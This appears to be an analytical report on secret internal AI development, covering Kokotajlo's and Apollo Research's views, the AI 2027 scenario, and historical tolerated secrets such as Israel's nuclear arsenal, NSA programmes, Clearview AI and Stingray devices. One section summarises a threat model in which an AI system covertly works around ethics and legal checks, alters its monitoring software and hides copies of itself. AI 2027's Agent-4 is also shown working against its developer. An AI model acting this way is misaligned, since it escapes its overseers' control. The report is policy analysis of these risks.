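Kokotajlo used to believe openness was harmful because it would intensify a race that the least careful developer would win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a qualified version of this view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good, while sharing code, science and possibly capabilities could make the competition closer. In a close race, a developer that pauses to make its system safer may lose to one that doesn't.

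Kokotajlo now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about secret AI development through spying, as the Soviet Union learned of the atomic bomb project while Congress was unaware of it. In that case, secrecy would mainly keep the American public ignorant.

Critics have replied that American AI companies don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Published test scores would show a company's rivals which research directions work and help those rivals raise money. If the rivals got access to the model, they could also train their own systems on its answers, a technique called distillation.

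How much a shorter lead matters depends on what the leader would do with it. Suppose a company is six months ahead and would spend half of that time on extra safety work. If publication cut its lead to four months, it would do two months of safety work instead of three, a loss to weigh against whatever outside researchers find. But a company that intended to spend none of its lead on safety would do no less safety work after publishing. The companies that guard their secrets best may also be the most careful in general, in which case a transparency rule would most disadvantage the companies one would most like to see ahead.

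A company has good reason to lock up a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them gains the model's capabilities. But it can still tell the public what the model can do, and Kokotajlo proposes roughly this compromise. Once internal models passed a certain score, the company would publish their results on all important tests, along with a *safety case*, a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering anyone. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

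Giving ten thousand researchers access to a model is riskier than publishing its scores, because some of them might misuse the model. Companies could limit how much each person uses it and check a sample of the conversations. These safeguards work less well for the "helpful-only" versions that some safety research needs, because a dangerous request may be a legitimate part of the research.

Some people also favour secrecy because they fear panic. A frightened public might sell shares, harass researchers or demand a law that makes things worse, and a few weeks of secrecy would let officials prepare. But this argument gets stronger as the system becomes more alarming, so it offers no basis for deciding when to end the secrecy. It also lets the people with the most to lose from a public reaction decide whether the public can handle the news.

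The "adaptation buffer" that Delaney and Acharya described does set an end date for secrecy, because the reason for it ends once the vulnerable software is repaired. But the people making the repairs have to know about the model, so the buffer is an argument for selective disclosure over a limited period rather than for keeping the system entirely inside the company.

### What could happen unseen

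In its primer on internal deployment, Apollo Research describes how a hidden AI system could gradually get out of control. A company tells the system to improve AI research. The system does this so well, perhaps cutting training costs to a third, that the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down, and it learns that it can succeed by quietly working around them. Eventually it may alter the monitoring software or hide copies of itself. Apollo Research calls such behaviour *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend.

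People could also misuse a hidden system to stage a coup. A coup normally needs many conspirators, any of whom can refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a very capable AI system might not need them. Outsiders could easily miss the preparations, because a company that improves its AI through software alone doesn't have to build new data centres or buy more chips.

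Apollo Research illustrates how fast this might go with a calculation. Suppose that better methods currently make AI training three times as efficient each year, so that a year later a company needs a third of the computing power for the same result. If internal AI systems raise that to nine times a year, a year of ordinary progress takes six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. The primer describes this as tripling the rate of progress. The yearly gain does triple, but progress is only twice as fast. Tripling the speed would require a 27-fold yearly gain, which would fit a year of ordinary progress into four months.

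With either figure, a delay that looks harmless now would hide much more progress later. A company that discloses its methods and models six months late conceals a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency at today's assumed pace and a threefold gain at the faster one. People who have accepted a six-month release gap may therefore end up with a larger hidden gain than the one they accepted.

The calculation assumes that the speed-up happens and lasts. A shortage of computing power for experiments might slow progress, or cheap models might do most of what expensive ones can. In either case, a hidden system would give its owner a smaller advantage, and keeping it secret would matter less.

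Apollo Research wants companies to describe a new internal system's abilities and risks to the staff who will work with it and to government agencies before they start using it. The agencies would also receive test results, safety measures and the rules on who may use the system, and in dangerous cases they might be able to veto a decision. In return, governments could offer help with security and energy supplies. The public would get only an outline of the safeguards, partly because Apollo Research fears that more detail would contribute to a race.

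Kokotajlo wants the public to know much more, and the disagreement depends on how much one trusts the officials. An agency that can test a system and stop its use may well catch a technical fault. But if the president is helping the company hide the project, telling the government does little to prevent a small group from gaining power. Apollo Research also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help only if someone outside that group received the reports.

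### Whether secrecy is possible at all

It is hard to keep a system secret if it has to learn from millions of conversations with customers. Kokotajlo accepts this but expects that a company could train AGI without those conversations. A company also needs revenue, but it can earn this by selling weaker models, and regular releases may lead people to assume that they are seeing its best work. According to Apollo Research, OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates voices, was over a year old when the company made it public.

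Large staffs leak information. Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, both became public after employees learned of them. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to need fewer people because AI systems would do much of the research. A company can monitor everything those systems write and erase their memories, whereas human employees may live with people who work for a competitor. The company could move staff it no longer needed to other projects, since mass dismissals would attract attention.

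Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. A company can use the same chips to serve customers and run secret research on the same day, and most of the buildings would already be standing when the research began. An analyst might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but would need usage figures that companies rarely publish.

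Raising money is harder without a product to show. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 followed the public success of ChatGPT. But investors have backed Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to release nothing until it has built a system far more capable than people. A secretive developer could show its results to a few large investors, but then more people would know the secret.

Advanced AI development is probably hardest to hide from foreign intelligence services. Even if they discover it, the public may not find out, because a government that learns a rival's secret may prefer to keep it, as in Carson's cases.

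An employee who wanted to warn the public would need more than a dramatic post online, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that "the machines are now improving themselves" would sound like marketing. Test logs, samples of the system's work or extensive internal correspondence would be more convincing. Investors and people in the industry might believe a rumour that legislators felt free to ignore.

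A company could probably hide a major advance from most of the public for a few months, but it would be much less likely to hide it from foreign spies. Keeping it from competitors would depend on how close they were to making the same advance and how much the company's staff talked.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and several co-authors turned these ideas into a story, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI systems to build the next. Some people learn about the systems much earlier than others.

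| Month in 2027 | Event | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research | A closed group of staff, company leaders, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies |
| February | OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to the government, and China steals it | US security agencies and the Chinese leadership |
| May | The president sees an early version of Agent-3 | The president and his advisers, but not the British government |
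| July | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases the weaker Agent-3-mini | The public |
| August | The US shares limited access to Agent-3 | Its closest intelligence allies |
| October | A whistleblower gives a memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times* | Everyone |

The memo reports signs that Agent-4, which now does most of OpenBrain's research, is working against the company. The newspaper also describes Agent-4's ability to help make biological weapons and to replace most office workers. A huge backlash follows, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to it. 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas executives and officials. Allied governments are furious that the US placated them with glimpses of obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

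The White House announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has established oversight. It sets up a committee of officials and company leaders and, after employees protest, drops the idea of replacing the chief executive. The committee must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. The story splits here into one ending in which the race continues and another in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

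Until October, the president in this story fits the definition of tacit acceptance fairly well. He knows about the internal systems, could stop them and allows them to continue, though his wish to beat China makes him partly a supporter. He acts after the public finds out. The leak also gives the public its first evidence that the system may be dangerous, so readers can't tell whether people are angry about the secrecy or the danger. A leak about a powerful but well-behaved model might cause much less trouble.

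In *AI 2027*, the public learns all at once about a secret system at one dominant company, OpenBrain. The real disclosures of 2026 came more than a year before that fictional date and were spread over several incidents. The Mythos leak exposed a model that Anthropic announced the following month. The attack on Hugging Face drew attention to unreleased models through the damage it did to another company, whereas a memo about suspicious behaviour exposes OpenBrain's troubles. Employees talked to reporters, as in *AI 2027*, but they worked at two competing companies and described models that each might withhold.

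### What scenarios and exercises can show

A month-by-month scenario has to specify who knows what, which can expose steps that a general argument skips. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain has promised to let British government testers examine its models before deployment. The promise covers only release to outsiders, so Britain learns nothing about the systems OpenBrain keeps for itself. This gap is a useful warning for negotiators even if nothing else in the scenario comes true.

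A scenario can be consistent and still be unlikely. If it depends on five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance of happening. *AI 2027* says that its uncertainty rises sharply after 2026 and that progress could be about five times faster or slower than it describes. A July 2025 update made the median forecast for a key step, AI that outperforms the best human programmers, a year and a half later. The scenario's figure of 20% of Americans calling AI the top problem is also invented rather than taken from a survey.

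In a tabletop exercise, participants make the decisions that a written scenario would set in advance. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, played between 2020 and 2024. Two teams represent governments and two represent technology companies. Each turn, every team divides up its AI research effort and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the results.

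Some recurring patterns in the games also appear in *AI 2027*. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. Players also often reached international agreements, though these were hard to sustain. In *AI 2027*, Chinese approaches about a treaty before the leak lead nowhere. The games suggest that *AI 2027* may have ruled out cooperation too quickly, though this evidence comes from players in the same room.

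The similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because both exercises start from a race between governments and companies. *Intelligence Rising* is mainly a teaching game, designed partly to make players more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The published lessons come from questioning three senior facilitators, who may remember dramatic sessions better than dull ones. The game also deliberately makes attention scarce by allowing only two policy actions per turn, so a slow government response might partly reflect the rules.

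The games are a poor guide to whether a real official would stay silent, because players don't face voters and don't lose their jobs or go to prison for leaking. The games also have no team representing the public.

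## Historical cases: state capabilities that others knew of and did not mention

Officials who keep a state secret leave records, and archives eventually show what many of them knew. Historians know a good deal about four such secrets: Israel's nuclear weapons, the Soviet pilots who fought in the Korean War, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of telephone records, and the software flaws the NSA kept for its own use. In all four cases, some people who could have objected knew at least part of the truth and said nothing in public.

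### Israel's nuclear weapons

Israel built a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. It had a nuclear device by 1967 but has never admitted having one. Its governments say only that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and they don't explain what "introduce" means.

Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) show that American officials concluded in 1968 and 1969 that Israel was close to having a nuclear bomb. Several senior officials, including Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird, wanted to stop Israel from getting one. A later release by the Archive (2014) describes a debate over whether to delay delivery of Phantom fighter jets that Israel had already bought. President Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. When two officials questioned the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, in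 July 1969, they had nothing to threaten him with, and he put off answering.

Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, seem to have reached an understanding about Israel's nuclear program in a private conversation on 26 September 1969. No written record of the conversation is available. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare one or let one become visible, and that in return Washington stopped pressing her. The White House then ended the annual American visits to Dimona.

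That July, national security adviser Henry Kissinger had told Nixon that Israel would probably have ten missiles with nuclear warheads by the end of 1970, according to The Washington Times (2009). Kissinger thought that if the United States couldn't prevent this, it should at least keep Israel's possession of the bomb from becoming an established international fact.

Hardly anyone else knew what the two leaders had agreed. The American ambassador to Israel and the State Department's senior official for the region asked for the minutes, and Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen any. In June 1970 an official on the Israel desk was still trying to arrange another visit to Dimona. The president accepted the Israeli bomb in 1969, but it is misleading to say that "the United States" did, because some of his own officials had objected in private and others, whom nobody had told to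 stop, kept working against it.

In 1975, a congressman asked what the State Department knew about Israel's nuclear weapons. Officials there decided not to say that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did. They feared that a leaked statement would have "the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among allies. *The New York Times* had already reported in 1970 that the government believed Israel had a bomb or could quickly assemble one.

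The most detailed exposure came from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, who gave photographs and technical descriptions to *The Sunday Times* in London, which published them on 5 October 1986. Experts who examined the material estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage.

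Washington's policy did not change. Vanunu had shown the public how large Israel's arsenal was, but he had told the American government little that would alter its interests, and Israel still hadn't confirmed anything. Arab governments had a reason not to press the issue, because a declared Israeli bomb would have increased the pressure on them to build their own. Some American politicians probably also stayed silent because they approved of an ally having a deterrent.

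In December 2006, Robert Gates, at his confirmation hearing for secretary of defense, listed Israel among the nuclear powers surrounding Iran. A few days later the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, seemed to do the same in a German television interview, and his office denied that he had meant it. Neither remark led to a change of policy. A slip that both governments can ignore is apparently much less dangerous than a formal statement.

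### What acknowledgement could do under American law

US law would not automatically cut off aid to Israel if Washington admitted that Israel has nuclear weapons, although fear of a cut-off is a common explanation for Washington's silence. The Symington Amendment, as now codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bars most aid to a country if the president determines that it has delivered or received uranium-enrichment equipment since 4 August 1977 without international safeguards. The Glenn Amendment has a similar rule for reprocessing equipment, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and also penalises a "non-nuclear-weapon state" that detonates a nuclear device.

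That term normally covers every country that had not tested a weapon before 1967, so it would include Israel. But having a bomb isn't enough to trigger these rules; the president has to find that a country made a forbidden transfer or carried out a test. Israel got its French equipment long before 1977. *Is US Aid to Israel Legal Under American Nonproliferation Law?* (2026) attributes the uninterrupted aid to the president's discretion.

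Acknowledgement would still make the discretion harder to use. Members of Congress could ask how Israel had built and maintained its arsenal since 1977, and a president who had admitted that the weapons exist could hardly refuse to investigate. If he found a forbidden enrichment transfer, he could waive the cut-off only by certifying, among other things, that he had "reliable assurances" that the country would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, which he could not credibly say of a declared nuclear power. The waiver for reprocessing transfers doesn't require this assurance.

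In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. Some government scientists suspected an Israeli test, but a White House panel judged that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. An official finding that Israel had tested a weapon would have immediately raised the question of aid, because an earlier version of the rule on detonations was already in force.

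The United States treated Pakistan differently in the same year. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway, 2000) recounts that President Carter found Pakistan in violation of the Symington Amendment for secretly building an enrichment plant. Between 1982 and 1990, Pakistan could receive American aid only because presidents waived the ban. The law can therefore have an effect, but a president can also decide that an ally matters more than enforcing it.

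### Soviet pilots in the Korean War

From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jets against American aircraft over North Korea. They wore North Korean uniforms, and their commanders told them to speak Korean on the radio. Few knew the language, so they carried cards with Korean phrases spelled in Cyrillic letters. They also had orders to stay away from territory where United Nations forces could capture them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991) reports that one pilot came down behind enemy lines and shot himself to avoid capture.

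These precautions didn't fool the Americans for long. American airmen heard the pilots speaking Russian under the stress of combat, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots Over MiG Alley*. A daily report from the CIA (1952) concluded from intercepted radio traffic that Soviet pilots were flying about 75 percent of the MiG-15s in combat that spring, and Chinese pilots about 10 percent. A joint intelligence estimate from the same month, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union.

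Paul Nitze, who then led the State Department's policy planning, later said that the American public would have demanded retaliation if it had known, and that the government didn't want a war with the Soviet Union. His account closely fits Carson's theory that rivals keep each other's secrets to prevent a wider war. But the remark comes from an unsigned article on the website Korean War Educator, and Nitze was explaining his own government's conduct.

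The government may also have wanted to protect the intercepts, since publishing the CIA's figures would have revealed to Moscow that Americans were listening. That can't be the whole explanation, because the government could have quoted its own pilots without mentioning any intercepts.

An American reporter confirmed the presence of Soviet pilots in 1951, and both governments denied it. In January 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)* quoted an unnamed academic who said that Soviet military writers discussed the pilots openly. The full story began to come out only in 1989, when Soviet veterans started to talk and the Soviet press printed their accounts.

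Those accounts surprised even people who had known the open secret. Outsiders had assumed that a few Soviet volunteers took part, but at least twelve Soviet air divisions had rotated through the war and some 70,000 air defence troops had served along the Chinese border. People who know that AI companies have better models than they sell may likewise badly underestimate how much better those models are.

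By 1989 the war had been over for 36 years, and nobody demanded retaliation. In 1998 former American pilots met Russian representatives to help find the remains of 45 Soviet airmen.

### The NSA's telephone records

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) explains that from 2006 the programme ran under a secret court order, renewed about every ninety days.

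Newspaper readers could have known about the NSA's phone programme from May 2006, when *USA Today* reported that the agency was building an enormous database of domestic calls. Some telephone companies disputed the story, the newspaper conceded that it couldn't confirm the role of two of them, and the government confirmed nothing. The report caused an outcry, but the programme continued for another nine years.

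The intelligence committees of Congress received classified briefings. In 2009 and 2011 the administration also sent them papers describing the programme, for other members to read before voting on whether to extend the law behind it. The House committee held briefings in 2011 but did not pass that year's paper on to the rest of the House. Some representatives therefore voted for the extension without knowing about the programme, so their votes are poor evidence that they accepted it.

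Committee members who did know were divided. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, supported the programme. Ron Wyden opposed it, but classification rules barred him from describing it in public. He warned the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so he could have revealed more there, but he would have risked his committee seat and his access to classified information.

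At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before, and both men knew the answer was false. Clapper later called it the least untruthful reply he could give and apologised for it.

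Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, later said that this answer helped persuade him to go public, although he had already contacted journalists before it was given. *The Guardian* published one of the secret court orders on 5 June 2013. The next day Clapper confirmed that the programme existed, and Feinstein said it had been running for seven years.

In July the House came within 12 votes of cutting off the programme's funding. Thirteen senators had asked the independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate, according to the website Free Government Information. The board reported in January 2014 that the programme had no valid legal basis, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton, but two of the five members opposed ending it before the government had a substitute.

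Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, almost two years after the first story. The law ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government could request specific ones with a court's approval. Congress might have taken longer if the old law had not just expired. A federal appeals court had also ruled in May that the programme went beyond what the law allowed.

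### The NSA's stock of software flaws

Intelligence agencies look for software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, because they can use them to break into foreign computers. If an agency tells the maker about a flaw, the maker can fix it, which makes users safer, but the agency loses its way in. EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, letting an intruder take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

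The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw behind its hacking tool EternalBlue only after learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later concluded that the hackers were North Korean. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. Organisations had almost two months to install the patch before the attack, but many had not done so.

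Hardly anyone outside the government knew about EternalBlue beforehand, so few people could have objected to it. The government's general practice of keeping some software flaws secret was much better known. A White House official had described in 2014 how the government decided which flaws to keep, and the NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of those that went through its review. The rest could include the most dangerous ones, so the figure offered limited reassurance.

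Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue to the theft of the military's Tomahawk missiles. Five days after WannaCry began, members of Congress introduced a bill to put the government's existing review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, into law, but it never passed. On 15 November the White House instead published a charter for the process. The charter named the agencies that take part, listed the considerations they must weigh and provided for annual reports. It also allowed exceptions, such as when an agreement with a foreign partner restricts disclosure. The government could still keep flaws secret, and the NSA did not confirm that EternalBlue had been its own.

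### The cases compared

| Case | Who knew | Why they kept quiet | How it came out | Official confirmation | What followed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's nuclear weapons | A few leaders and officials, later the press | To avoid a crisis in the region and with allies | Press reports from 1970, Vanunu in 1986 | None | American policy unchanged decades later |
| Soviet pilots in Korea | Airmen and intelligence agencies on both sides | Fear of a wider war, perhaps protection of intercepts | A press report in 1951, Soviet veterans from 1989 | Only long after the war | No retaliation, and a joint search for remains in 1998 |
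| NSA telephone records | Intelligence committees, some other members of Congress | Approval, or secrecy rules | A press report in 2006, Snowden's documents in 2013 | The day after Snowden's first disclosure | A new law after two years |
| EternalBlue | The NSA and perhaps a few other officials | Its value for spying | Theft, publication and an attack in 2017 | None for the tool | A published charter six months after the attack |

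Exposure alone often achieved little. The public learned something important from Vanunu's photographs, the 1951 report from Korea and the *USA Today* story, but the policies continued. Disclosure did lead to reform when officials confirmed Snowden's document within a day, and when WannaCry damaged hospitals and businesses that had no part in the secret.

This fits Carson's view that people can tolerate an exposed secret as long as nobody confirms it, but the cases are a weak test of his other claim, that confirmation is dangerous. Israel never confirmed its arsenal, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had. Confirmation in Korea came too late to matter. In the telephone records case, confirmation came a day after the prominent leak, so the reaction could have been to either.

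The press revealed much the same programme in 2006 and 2013, so comparing the two helps somewhat. The reaction in 2013 was far stronger, and confirmation may have been the reason. But memories of the 2001 attacks had also faded, and Snowden's documents produced new stories for months. The public had heard Clapper deny the programme, so some of the anger was about the lie.

It probably also mattered whom the capability affected. American voters were not the targets of Israel's weapons, and a quarrel over Soviet pilots could have endangered them. The NSA, by contrast, was collecting their telephone records. If the same holds for AI, people may tolerate a rumoured theorem-proving model for much longer than one that has broken into their hospital's computers.

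Even where acceptance ended, the two reforms changed the rules for using a capability but did not remove it. American investigators could still get telephone records, and the NSA could still keep software flaws secret.

### Secrets that never came out

All four secrets are famous because somebody eventually revealed them, which makes secrecy look less durable than it is. Suppose a government has 100 such secrets, 30 come out, and 20 of those cause a scandal. A historian would find that two-thirds of the known secrets caused a scandal, although only one-fifth of all the secrets did.

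The gaps are also uneven. In the ISSF roundtable on Carson's book, the political scientist Dan Reiter warns that states often conceal or destroy records of secret operations, and that evidence may be thinnest for operations that were recent, small or run by authoritarian governments. Carson's theory correctly explained 12 of the 16 interventions he examined, but he could examine only those that had left enough evidence. There is also some bias in the other direction, because leaks that nobody reacts to are easy to forget and historians write fewer books about them.

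These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often acceptance lasts. Israel's case does show that a secret can survive detailed exposure.

### Why companies may find it harder

A state can do more than a company to punish people who reveal its secrets. Israel abducted and imprisoned Vanunu, and Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid an American trial. A company can dismiss or sue an employee, and theft of trade secrets can be a crime, but a company would need a government's help to impose anything comparable.

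States can also claim a right to some secrets, because voters elect the officials who keep them and legislative committees are supposed to oversee those officials, though Clapper's testimony shows how badly that oversight can work. An AI company answers mainly to its owners, so citizens who would forgive their government for hiding a weapon may not forgive a company for hiding something equally dangerous.

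Governments are also freer to act against a company than against another state. Nixon could not have closed Dimona by order, and Truman would have risked a world war by exposing the Soviet pilots in Korea. A government that dislikes what an AI company is doing within its borders can hold hearings, pass a law or go to court. Its silence is therefore better evidence of acceptance than Truman's silence about the pilots, provided that the government knows about the capability and doesn't depend on the company for its own defence.

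## Historical cases: capabilities held by companies and scientists

A government can be a company's customer as well as its regulator, which gives officials a reason to keep the company's secrets. American police forces were in that position with two surveillance tools, the face-recognition service Clearview AI and a device that tracks mobile phones. Scientists knew beforehand about dangerous bird flu research in 2011 and gene-edited babies in 2018, but those who knew raised an effective alarm only in the bird flu case. In 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but initially refused to release it.

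### Clearview AI

A police officer who uploads a stranger's photograph to Clearview AI gets back other pictures of that person from the internet. The company built its database by copying billions of images from social media and other websites without asking permission. It had been selling the service to police since 2017, according to DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020), but few people outside law enforcement had heard of it before *The New York Times* published a long report on 18 January 2020.

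Google could have offered a similar face search tool much earlier. "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference in May 2011. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes the remark but questions whether to believe him. Earlier that month, Schmidt had predicted that some other company would "cross that line", according to Newser's *Google* (2011). Kashmir Hill, who wrote the *Times* report, later said that Meta had also developed a powerful face search engine, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported. Both companies chose not to sell the technology, and a start-up sold it instead.

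Many police officers knew about Clearview before the public did. According to an August 2019 record from Atlanta, about 200 agencies were using it. The record came out through MuckRock, a website that helps people request government documents, and its partner Open the Government, whose requests supplied some of the material for the *Times*. Clearview told the *Times* that more than 600 agencies had become customers.

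These officers mostly kept quiet because they approved of the product, rather than just tacitly accepting it. Emails from the police in Clifton, New Jersey, show that they valued being able to identify people in the street without telling them. Clearview gave free trials to almost any officer who signed up, and BuzzFeed News found officers using it without their superiors' knowledge, so some superiors had no chance to approve or accept it.

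The first official reactions came within a week. Senator Ed Markey sent the company a list of questions, including who its customers were, as reported in The Hill's *Democratic senator presses facial recognition company after reports of law enforcement collaboration*. On 24 January New Jersey's attorney general, Gurbir Grewal, told county prosecutors to stop using the app immediately, according to Karp (2020), in *Will Others Follow NJ's Lead In Banning Facial Recognition App?* His office said the ban would last "until we get a better handle on the situation", a phrase quoted in Biometric Update's *New Jersey law enforcement blocked from using facial recognition tech*. It suggests that the state's chief law enforcement officer knew little about a tool his own police were using. Twitter demanded that Clearview stop copying its users' photos and delete those it had, as Newcomb (2020) reported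 in *What is Clearview AI and why is it raising so many privacy red flags?*

Clearview refused to give Senator Markey its client list, but hackers stole it within weeks. The company's lawyer, Ekeland (2020), told Markey that he knew of no abuse and that "all the harm is speculative".

Britain's data protection authority fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, according to Silicon UK, and told it to delete its data on UK residents. Clearview challenged the authority's jurisdiction and won before a tribunal in 2023, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in 2025. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In the United States, Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies. A separate settlement in 2025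 gave people whose faces it had collected a 23 percent stake in the company, which could not afford a large cash payment.

The ACLU settlement placed few restrictions on the police, who kept using the service. By 2023 at least 3,100 American agencies used it, according to Engadget's *Clearview CEO claims company's database of scraped images is now 30 billion strong*. That figure may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones, since a department might count as a user if a single officer had a free trial. The company told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police, but no police force has confirmed this. US Customs and Border Protection bought licences for two local offices in 2025 and for its national intelligence units in February 2026. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* puts the later contract at $225,000 and the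 database at more than 60 billion images, about twenty times its size in 2020.

### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator imitates a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it, so the police can see which phones are in the area or find a particular one. The best-known model is the Stingray. A Baltimore detective testified in 2015 that his department had used such devices to track 4,300 phones since 2007, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank.

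Judges and defence lawyers often did not know that the police were doing this. The FBI required local forces to sign a non-disclosure agreement before using a simulator. The oldest in the Center for Human Rights and Privacy's collection, *Non-Disclosure Agreements Between FBI and Local Law Enforcement for StingRay*, is Baltimore's, from July 2011. The FBI's stated reason, which the ACLU found in a court declaration, was that suspects who knew what the devices could do might take countermeasures. The Baltimore detective said that the agreement limited what he could say in court and that the FBI had coached him on his testimony.

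In 2015 the New York Civil Liberties Union won a lawsuit that made the full text of one agreement public. The agreement allowed the FBI to ask for a case to be dropped if continuing it would reveal details of the technology, according to MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last*.

Some prosecutors dropped cases or offered generous deals. In a Florida armed robbery case, the defendant faced years in prison until his lawyer demanded evidence about the Stingray. Prosecutors then offered six months' probation, according to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website. The Intercept (2016) reports that the FBI had told prosecutors in Florida and New York to offer deals or drop cases to protect the secret. Defence lawyers who learned of these outcomes had good reason to ask whether the police had used a simulator, which made the secret harder to protect in later cases.

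In May 2015 the FBI clarified, in effect, that the agreements did not oblige police to drop prosecutions. Techdirt's *FBI Says It Has No Idea Why Law Enforcement Agencies Are Following The Terms Of Its Stingray Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2015) called this disingenuous, because police departments were only following the text of the agreements. The complete agreement partly supports this criticism, since it shows that the FBI had reserved the right to request a dismissal, but it does not show how often the FBI used that right.

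That September, the Justice Department began requiring federal agents to get a search warrant, based on probable cause, before using a simulator, except in emergencies and a few other exceptional circumstances. Agents also had to delete data about bystanders' phones promptly. The policy covered local police when they worked with federal agents but not when they acted alone, so state legislatures and courts had to set the rules for those cases. In April 2016 a Baltimore judge reluctantly threw out key evidence in a murder case because the police had used a simulator without a warrant.

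The non-disclosure agreements became less common but did not disappear. Adeline Lee, a former ACLU paralegal, recounts that the FBI at first refused to say whether it still required them. Records that the ACLU later obtained contain no sign of agreements for simulators that police bought after 2018, but in 2020 the FBI still required them from anyone using its own devices. That year, New York City passed a law requiring its police to publish how they use surveillance technologies, which the privacy group EPIC had campaigned for. None of these reforms ended the use of simulators, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites recent reports that US immigration officers use them too.

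### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two scientists wanted to publish results that the American government wanted to keep partly secret. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each found that H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. The virus rarely infects people but kills more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both projects. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in September, and both teams had sent papers to leading journals.

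That autumn the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. Its members debated privately for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. They unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government accepted the advice and announced it on 20 December, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The recommendation was not binding, and board members called it unprecedented in the life sciences.

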